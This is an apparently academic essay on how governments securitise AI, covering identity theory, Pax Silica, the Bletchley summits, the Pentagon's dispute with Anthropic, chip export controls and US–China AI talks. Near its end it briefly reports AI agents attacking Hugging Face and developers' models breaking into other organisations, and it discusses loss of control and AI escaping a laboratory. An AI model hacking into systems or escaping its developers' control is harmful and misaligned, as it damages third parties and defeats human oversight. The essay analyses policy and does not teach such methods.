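Anyone who warns that "China is trying to overtake us" is also defining who "us" is. In *Writing Security* (1992), a book about American foreign policy, the political scientist David Campbell argued that describing threats also shapes a nation's identity, because officials who repeatedly describe what is foreign and dangerous are telling citizens what kind of country they live in. Most scholars had assumed that a nation exists first and then looks abroad for threats.

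Campbell's argument starts from the fact that people face far more hazards than a government could ever treat as threats. Officials don't simply pick the ones that kill the most people, so the choice depends on interpretation. A nation's identity also needs upkeep, because its borders, population and customs all change. Warnings of danger help maintain that identity by contrasting the nation with something it is not. Campbell pointed to NSC-68, the 1950 paper that set out American Cold War strategy. NSC-68 said the United States would probably pursue part of that strategy even without a Soviet threat. Campbell took this as a sign that the Cold War was also about what America stood for.

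Campbell drew on the philosopher William Connolly, who held that an identity needs something different from itself, and that people are then tempted to treat the difference as evil. Because people can resist that temptation, it doesn't follow that every identity needs an enemy.

Scholars of ontological security took the idea further. They borrowed the term, which means an actor's sense of a stable identity, from psychiatry and sociology and applied it to states. They argue that a state can draw its identity from routines and friendships as well as from enemies, and that it can grow attached to a dangerous rivalry because the rivalry gives it a familiar role. A country used to leading in technology might find falling behind disturbing even if nobody attacked it.

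### What governments mean by trust in AI

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, looked for this kind of security in government writing about AI. They read 31 documents from 2015 to 2023: 11 Chinese, 11 American and nine from the European Union. They started from a list of national AI policies kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and used other research to choose the most influential texts. The Chinese documents include the industrial plan Made in China 2025 and a foreign ministry paper on AI ethics. The American ones include Trump's 2019 order on leadership in AI, the NSCAI's final report and four Pentagon documents. The European ones include the Commission's first draft of the AI Act.

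Two researchers each coded half of the documents. They recorded how officials imagined people working with AI and what future they expected from it, then the team discussed the doubtful cases. They interpreted the results using human–computer interaction, the study of how people use machines and what makes people willing to rely on them.

All three governments described AI as a helpful tool, its risks as problems that testing and good design could solve, and its military uses as an advantage. They also wanted the public to trust it. In 2020 the White House warned that refusing to use AI because of possible harms "could be just as problematic", since the nation would lose the benefits. Schmid and her co-authors think such passages reassure citizens that somebody competent is in charge and reassure officials of their own competence.

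Each government presented itself differently. The EU presented itself as the protector of citizens' rights, making AI trustworthy by letting a person oversee and overrule it. The United States presented itself as a confident inventor. The NSCAI invoked Thomas Edison's modesty about electricity, which made AI look like the next step in a national history of invention, and American officials were more willing than the others to describe AI as a teammate. China's government presented itself as bringing harmony and spreading the benefits of AI to "all regions, all industries and all groups equally" while seizing the initiative from foreign competitors. It mostly treated trust as a matter of fixing technical flaws.

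The article's account of how China sees itself rests on thin evidence. Nearly all the quotations about harmony and a "beautiful future" come from one 2018 report by an institute at Tsinghua University, which is a weaker guide to Beijing's views than a State Council plan would be. The American sample leans towards defence, since four of the six documents classed as military are American. The two coders also split the documents between them, so the article has no measure of how often they would have agreed.

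It is also hard to think of a text that would have counted against the theory. Schmid and colleagues read European officials' long lists of risks both as a way to build trust and as a source of anxiety. American officials came to see machines as teammates rather than tools, and Schmid and colleagues treat this change as compatible with a secure identity, although the theory usually ties security to routine. A close reading like this can show that the documents flatter the governments that issued them, but it can't show that officials wrote them to protect a sense of self, because officials who only wanted people to buy and use AI would have written much the same.

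Only one of the 31 documents is later than 2022, so the confident tone mostly predates official worry about loss of control. A government that sees itself as the manager of risk should find it painful to admit that it may be unable to manage one. But Burnham admitted this in a November 2026 warning, and then offered Britain as the convener of an international agreement, which gave the country another respectable role.

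Schmid and her co-authors found no sign that trust in AI made these governments less inclined to see one another as competitors or threats.

### Amodei's entente

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that backed it. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted the offer, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing. Aschenbrenner had made a similar appeal to the "free world" a few months earlier.

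Fear of autocracies with powerful AI holds this coalition together. China and Russia are outside it, but Amodei allowed that they could join, so his "we" is less rigid than the one Campbell found in the Cold War. To join, however, China would have to accept lasting military inferiority, and it is difficult to imagine a Chinese security adviser recommending that.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, called the entente a delusion. He argued that nobody knows how to control the AI the coalition would be racing to build, so winning the race could be as disastrous as losing it. Supporters answer, as Aschenbrenner did, that a lead would allow time for safety work. But dividing democracies from autocracies is an odd way to guard against loss of control.

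Anthropic itself found the line hard to keep. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September.

### Pax Silica

The United States built a coalition around AI supply chains, but not all of its members are democracies. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, lists seven countries that signed the founding text in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* instead dates the founding to 11 December and counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the members. The earlier date may come from the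 *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which the two governments signed on 11 December. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026.

India joined Pax Silica in February. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Indian press first saw it as a semiconductor club, and some commentators expected insiders to use it to control supply-chain chokepoints. The European Commission signed for the EU in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, and 35 countries supporting a separate statement on the opportunities of AI.

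The stated purpose is to secure everything that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to act together against dumping, which means selling abroad so cheaply that competitors fail. They do not mention China or democracy. They use "trust" and related words five times, nearly always about partners, suppliers and networks. The officials whom Schmid and her co-authors studied wanted people to trust the technology itself, whereas the signatories are mostly concerned with which country it comes from. They also worry about foreign "control" of sensitive technology and infrastructure.

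Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, was more direct about the adversary. In Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the transcript of a public talk in January, he said that opponents were using supply chains as weapons and dependency "as a leash". He blamed a crisis in the world economy on China's export controls. But he also said that Pax Silica was "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". Some members of the coalition trade heavily with China, which gives it good reason not to name China in its documents.

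On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which covers the theft and smuggling of AI technology and attacks on the ports, power supplies and networks that support it. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

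Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected that the technology should benefit all humanity and said that China opposed closed groups and divisions along ideological lines. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building an exclusive "small circle" in the name of security. It is easy for China to appeal to all humanity when other countries formed the smaller group, and China has its own reasons to want open access to foreign chips.

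Pax Silica would be the wrong group if the threat were a dangerous training run. A country trying to stop one needs to talk to everyone capable of starting one, and China has some of the leading developers. American officials seem to have understood this. In the week before the declaration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to agree with Beijing on ways to warn each other about safety problems and share testing methods.

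### The states that met at Bletchley

The countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 shared a danger but no common enemy. They included China, the United States and nine of the ten countries that later signed in San Francisco. Russia was not among them because Britain had not invited it. China's role was limited even then. It attended the first day of the summit but not the second, when a smaller group of mostly Western-aligned governments agreed with companies on plans to test models.

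The group kept changing. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the host shifted the focus mainly to inclusive and sustainable AI, and different governments identified with it. China signed the Paris statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security.

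A smaller group of governments did more practical work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, to help the public bodies that test AI agree on methods. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members tested the same models together, once in ten languages, to find out whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in the others. China was not a member, although Chinese institutions had set up a counterpart to the safety institutes by early 2025.

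By then, "safety" was losing favour. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name refers to a method instead of a danger. This probably helped keep the United States in, since a government that dislikes talk of AI safety can still want accurate tests. It also left members free to disagree about the purpose of the tests.

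Six of Pax Silica's seven founders, all except Israel, were also founding members of the network. A state can therefore belong to a group that has an adversary and to one that doesn't at the same time.

It is unclear whether this refutes the claim that a shared identity needs an enemy. The network has survived a change of name and a change of American government without one, and its members never described China as a threat to it. But they were mostly allies and partners of the United States, so an older division between friends and rivals may have helped unite them without being mentioned. Bletchley included countries from both sides of that division, and it produced a declaration and further summits but no binding commitments. Someone who believes that identity needs an enemy could argue that the signatories never formed a shared identity.

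That reply makes the claim impossible to disprove, because any group without an enemy can be dismissed as not really a group. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh gave a better answer in 2005, arguing that a collective identity does not need outsiders, partly because its own members can recognise one another as belonging to it. Wæver's example was the European Union, which he suggested had defined itself against Europe's own past of war. States that fear loss of control have no comparable shared catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026 come closest, but most governments saw them as something that had happened to others.

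Another explanation for the Bletchley Declaration's weakness is that signing it imposed no obligations. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked without an enemy, and perhaps without much feeling of common humanity, because it set limits, helped poorer countries meet them and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Cooperation may need terms like these more than a shared identity.

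### Safety advocates and China hawks

In Washington, people who fear losing control of AI are often on the same side as people who fear China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper from March 2025, had an author from each camp and a third with government experience. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had bought a newspaper advertisement that January telling Trump that America had to win the AI war. Eric Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI. The three proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project to seize sole control of advanced AI, in order to deter one another from trying. They also proposed that governments keep chips and model files away from terrorists, and that the United States make more of its own chips.

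China hawks and AI safety advocates can support the same measure for different reasons. Hawks want to limit chip exports so that the Chinese army has worse AI, while safety advocates may want the same limit because it leaves fewer developers in the race and gives the leader room to slow down. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require that exported advanced chips have a way to verify their location. Hawks see this as a way to catch smugglers, and safety advocates also see it as practice for a treaty limiting AI training, which inspectors could not enforce without knowing where the chips were. Better security at AI laboratories also appeals to both camps because it helps against the dangers that each worries about.

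Some politicians fear both China and losing control of AI. In 2025 Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI research off from China. That year he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced systems for government testing, including for loss of control.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement on what to do, without agreement on why, "incompletely theorized". Such an agreement works as long as nobody has to explain their reasons. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended these agreements for AI policy in 2021, in response to a dispute between people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones.

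The alliance between AI safety advocates and China hawks is strongest when they share an opponent. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, and people in both groups objected. Nvidia, which wants the sales, is clearly outside the alliance. So are Chinese scientists who fear losing control of AI, although they agree with the safety advocates about the danger. Export controls make it harder for these scientists to argue at home for cooperation with Americans. People who worry mainly about biased or intrusive AI get little from either group.

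A large American lead in AI would probably split the alliance between hawks and safety advocates. Hawks would want to keep the lead, while safety advocates would want to use it to develop AI more slowly and carefully. A proposal for joint limits with Beijing would split the alliance sooner, because safety advocates would be treating the hawks' enemy as a partner. If the alliance splits, hawks have the better position because export controls already exist and have agencies to run them, whereas a treaty would have to start from nothing.

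### Chips, markets and military advantage

The members' interests can explain much of this without any theory of identity. Helberg said in January that winning the AI race meant winning market share, and that the countries in Pax Silica had roughly 76 per cent of the world's capacity to make semiconductors. (A share that large probably includes Taiwan, which had not signed.) The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* lists what the members contribute: chipmaking in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, engineers in India, and money from the sovereign wealth funds of at least three members. On this account, the Emirates and Qatar belong because they can pay. An alliance based on a shared attachment to democracy would have excluded them, so interest explains the membership better than Amodei's entente does.

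Self-interest also explains much in other cases. If export controls worked, Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors and Nvidia would lose customers. Small countries in the network of institutes get access to expertise they could not afford alone.

Taiwan is harder to explain this way. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so a club based on capability alone would have admitted it first, but Elcano lists it as a guest. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and they have strong reasons not to provoke Beijing by treating it as one. Those reasons are partly commercial, but the underlying dispute is about whether Taiwan counts as a nation.

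The word "dependency" raises the same difficulty. American officials describe reliance on Chinese minerals as a danger and reliance on Japanese chemicals as a partnership. Behaviour explains part of the difference, because China has used its exports to put pressure on other countries. Japan did something similar in July 2019, when it tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korea's chipmakers needed, during a quarrel over forced labour in the Second World War. But China's controls affected far more of the world, and Japan and South Korea had settled their quarrel by the time they helped found Pax Silica six years later. The rest of the difference seems to depend on the prior judgement Campbell described about which countries are "us".

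European businesses may not see Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, notes that American officials have framed European reliance on it that way, and asks whether European firms that have had good experience with the hardware will accept the warning. The European Commission promised "new opportunities for European business" when it joined Pax Silica (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). If those opportunities fail to appear, European firms will have little reason to pay more for a chip because it comes from an ally.

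## What governments did after the warnings

By the end of 2026, officials and company heads had been warning about frontier AI for more than three years. To judge whether those warnings succeeded as securitising moves, a researcher has to look at what governments did and which laws they used.

An exceptional measure suspends a rule that normally protects the people it affects. A routine measure applies an ordinary law in the usual way. A measure is voluntary if nobody can punish a party for ignoring it. Some of the measures below fit their labels only loosely.

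| Measure | Kind | Legal basis | Danger named | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, from October 2022 | Routine, with a disputed extension in November 2026 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Chinese military gains, and access through foreign data centres | In force, though some sales continue under licence |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, March 2026 | Exceptional | Two laws on government purchasing | A supplier might make its model refuse military tasks | One court struck down one designation, another court upheld the other |
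| Suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Exceptional | Export controls | Misuse, to judge by the safeguards officials asked about | Officials accepted the release of Fable 5 after negotiations |
| EU enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 | Routine | AI Act of 2024 | Systemic risk | The Commission can investigate, fine and order recalls |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Voluntary | None | Serious incidents and misunderstandings | Both governments still have to settle how the channel works |
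| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | None | Weak controls inside companies, to judge by the remedies | Six companies signed |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon used Claude, but Anthropic insisted on limiting its use by contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the limits because he feared that officials might use the model for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In March, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the government to keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

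Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation based on a military purchasing law. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

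On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers suppliers who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" what they sell. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its model after the Pentagon installed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law is about what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress meant to let the government blacklist a contractor for openly and honestly enforcing its own restrictions.

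The surviving designation covers only Defense Department work, so other agencies may still use Claude. By 13 November Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Such requests usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considered this one more likely than most to succeed because one judge had dissented and a court in California had ruled the other way.

This measure comes closest of all to meeting the strictest test of securitisation. The majority excused the lack of normal process by citing urgency, and noted that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. An audience that could have refused therefore tolerated a shortcut for the sake of security. A sceptic could reply that the other audience, Judge Lin, did refuse, and that officials broke no rule because Congress wrote an urgent procedure into the statute.

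The danger was also unusual, because the Pentagon feared limits it had not chosen, whereas people who fear loss of control want developers to build limits into their models. Both worried that Claude would act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, but they disagreed about who those people were. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a haulage contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk too.

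### Fable 5 and foreign users

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. In practice, this took the new Fable 5 model off the market altogether, according to *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by the AI policy writer Leicht. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of online customers can't easily check their nationality, which is probably why a restriction on foreigners affected Americans too.

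Leicht calls the measure an overreaction by an administration that felt left out of the decision to release the model. Officials accepted the release after long negotiations in which Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model refuses them. Leicht expects officials to overreach again with later restrictions, and critics to make them withdraw only part of each one.

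The episode also makes it less reassuring that government review of frontier models is voluntary. Under a recent executive order on AI and cyber security, developers can show the government a frontier model about four weeks before release, and the NSA helps decide which models matter to national security. No law requires developers to take part. But Leicht reports that OpenAI temporarily held back its 5.6 series at the government's request, and thinks no sensible developer will release a frontier model without asking first. If developers always comply, courts will never rule on whether the government had the power to compel them.

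### Chips that China can rent

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department said that China was using such chips to build weapons and to abuse human rights. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export rules from the usual duty to consult the public first and from most court review. The Act therefore lets officials move as quickly as they would in an emergency.

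A Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect four days later.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. The rule also applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo and from Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a Malaysian owner that already has the chips needs American permission if it later takes on a large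 Chinese customer. Exporters also need licences for shipments to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The announcement mentions protecting national security but does not name China, which the rule covers as one of the listed embargoed countries. It also says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

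The law firm also doubts that the rule has a sound legal basis. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip or software. It had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, but then issued the rule without it. If a court or Congress accepts the rule anyway, this extension will be a stronger example of an exceptional measure than the original controls.

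The export controls are still looser than warnings about survival would suggest. BIS will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that these companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips. If he is right, the controls may be pushing China to build the industry they were meant to hold back, although he also thought that industry was probably many years behind.

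### Promises in Washington, powers in Brussels

On 29 September 2026, the day he renamed the technology, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

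Biden had also relied on company promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised his White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. The two administrations described the danger differently but chose nearly the same measure, which suggests that Washington's reluctance to legislate mattered more than the framing. The promises might still have some legal effect, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads its customers about its own conduct. The commission's chairman is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the accord.

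Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose the fines already described. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

A recall would be drastic, but it would follow ordinary legal procedure. The European Parliament and the member states voted for the law in 2024, and the developer can answer the Commission's case and go to court. The American government took Fable 5 off the market with none of that preparation. European officials thus gained a lasting power over dangerous models without declaring an emergency, although they will probably need more time to use it.

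### Washington and Beijing on a shared danger

US chip controls are meant to counter a threat from China, but losing control of advanced AI would threaten China too. Talks between the two governments on AI are therefore the best test of whether rivals can act on a shared danger. Their presidents agreed to hold these talks when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

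During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The American version calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese version calls them an "AI Dialogue", even though the White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), claims that both sides agreed on the new name.

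Xi and Trump also spoke differently about AI. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China took the same position (The Korea Times, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

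Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, and that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". A hotline can work without a definition, because a leader who is frightened enough will use it, but a duty to warn needs one. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement for AI would have to specify, for example, whether the United States must tell China about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, or only about an attack that spread to Chinese servers. Without such a rule, each government can conceal an embarrassing incident and claim that it did not count.

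Bessent was more specific in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and to share ways of keeping people in charge of the technology. This framing treats AI as a risk to both countries rather than a threat from an enemy.

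Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. But VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted an account by the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That account shows what Xi proposed, but is weaker evidence of what both men accepted.

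The understanding is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. A general could click once to approve 1,000 targets chosen by a machine and claim that a human had been involved. In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but binds the two governments even less.

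It deals mainly with officers handing decisions to machines, which is only one way people could lose control. The incident channel covers an AI system that escapes from a commercial laboratory. The Pentagon's position may be consistent, even though it had punished Anthropic after a dispute that was partly about autonomous weapons. Hegseth could accept human control and still insist that the government, not a supplier, should decide what human control means. He had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

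The United States still gave its rivalry with China at least as much weight as the shared danger. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. His claim that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from such models can't be right, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their own models broke into other organisations that year.

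The governments' response therefore does not meet Buzan and Wæver's standard for macrosecuritisation, and it fits the pattern Sears described. Still, two governments that compete over chips have agreed in principle to warn each other. Their competition may even have helped them agree, since neither side had to give anything up.

Later news from the military talks suggests that an oral understanding might be slow to become a written one. American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. The Korea Times reported in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief,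 said on 1 December that Washington sought "strategic stability" and was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

### Can a prediction bring about what it predicts?

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, proposed deterrence by sabotage. A state that feared a rival's bid for superintelligence could respond with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. It argued that the great powers were already in this position because sabotage is fairly easy.

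A week later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objected to the assumption that security agencies would soon take over AI. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School, to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial actors to security officials. He argues that some groups could benefit from predicting such a shift. Established developers could use government ties to keep out new competitors, defence contractors could attract investors, and safety advocates could win over Republicans who would never regulate an ordinary product. Others, he says, hear the prediction and prepare for it. Think tanks rewrite their proposals in security terms, donors fund more of this work, and people stop debating whether securitisation is wise.

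Leicht thought the evidence of early 2025 pointed the other way. Pentagon spending on frontier AI was small, and Trump had presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Leicht also warned that the shift would be hard to reverse, because secrecy keeps outside experts from challenging officials and contracts create groups with an interest in keeping them.

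Leicht himself gave the best reply. By August 2026 he believed that securitisation would happen and that the risks behind it were real. His later essay attributes securitisation mostly to events. OpenAI's model had attacked Hugging Face, and small banks' fears about cyber security had drawn Bessent into AI policy. If frightening incidents would have moved officials anyway, essays written in 2025 matter less. Leicht now wants to limit the damage by spreading power among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. He also suggests an investigator that could demand evidence but not regulate, like the American board that examines air crashes.

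Both accounts can be partly true, since officials may act because of events but take their ideas from earlier essays. Governments have not nationalised a laboratory or publicly threatened to sabotage one, which is what the boldest predictions described. They have expanded export controls, but these were in place before either prediction. This is rough evidence against the claim that the essays steered policy, but not against the milder claim that they made security language normal.

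### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of lowering the standard of safety while claiming to raise it. They define a risk threshold as the level of risk above which somebody must act. Their argument starts with the ideas of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level people accept in everyday life, and a far lower target for designers. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

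Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have taken over that decision for AI. In their view, talk of an arms race and of extinction makes ordinary failures seem acceptable for the sake of speed. Developers also borrow engineering terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, but apply them to less rigorous checks. If the armed forces then adopt unreliable models in the name of security, an adversary can exploit the faults, leaving the country less secure.

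Developers' published frameworks partly support this. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies a number of deaths but no acceptable probability, and Starr's method requires both. A defender could argue that nobody knows how to calculate the probability, because a general-purpose model has countless uses and fails in unfamiliar ways. That is a reasonable argument for allowing the research, but a weak one for putting the model in a weapon.

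Their criticism is too broad, though. They describe "AI safety" proponents as working to speed up military adoption, but many of those proponents want to slow AI down, and Anthropic lost Pentagon work because it refused to drop its limits. But Anthropic had already sold its model to the Pentagon, and Amodei argues that democracies must keep the lead. They also oversimplify the history. Until 1974 one American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so the public's representatives had less control over nuclear safety than Starr's principle required.

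### Does the race prevent regulation?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments are giving up safety rules to win the AI race and wrongly expect this to make them more secure. He says a lead doesn't last because techniques spread quickly. On one measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He also argues that removing rules doesn't reliably speed up innovation, and that weaker oversight makes every country more exposed to disinformation, biological weapons and, eventually, loss of control over AI.

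Supporters of the race reply that even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself, and that a country that regulates alone mostly gives its advantage to others. Abiri can't rebut the first point with his figures, because it concerns a kind of progress that had not happened when he wrote. The second is a good argument for rules that rivals adopt together, which Abiri also wants.

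The record of 2026 fits a narrower version of his claim. Fear of China did not prevent all regulation, since it helped to justify a rule that covers data centres in Malaysia and Brazil. China regulates AI at home while trying to catch up. In Washington, the race seems to have made it harder to restrict what American developers can build, but easier to restrict what foreigners can obtain. Concern about money was another obstacle to restricting American developers. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he would accept "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

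### Why the order of events proves little

Every measure in the table came after a warning, but there were so many warnings that almost any measure would have. The first chip controls came before ChatGPT and seven months before the extinction statement, so that statement cannot have caused them. They followed the NSCAI's final report of March 2021, which called for tighter limits on the sale of chipmaking equipment to China. But China's growing military strength could have prompted both the report and the controls, so the controls might have come without the report.

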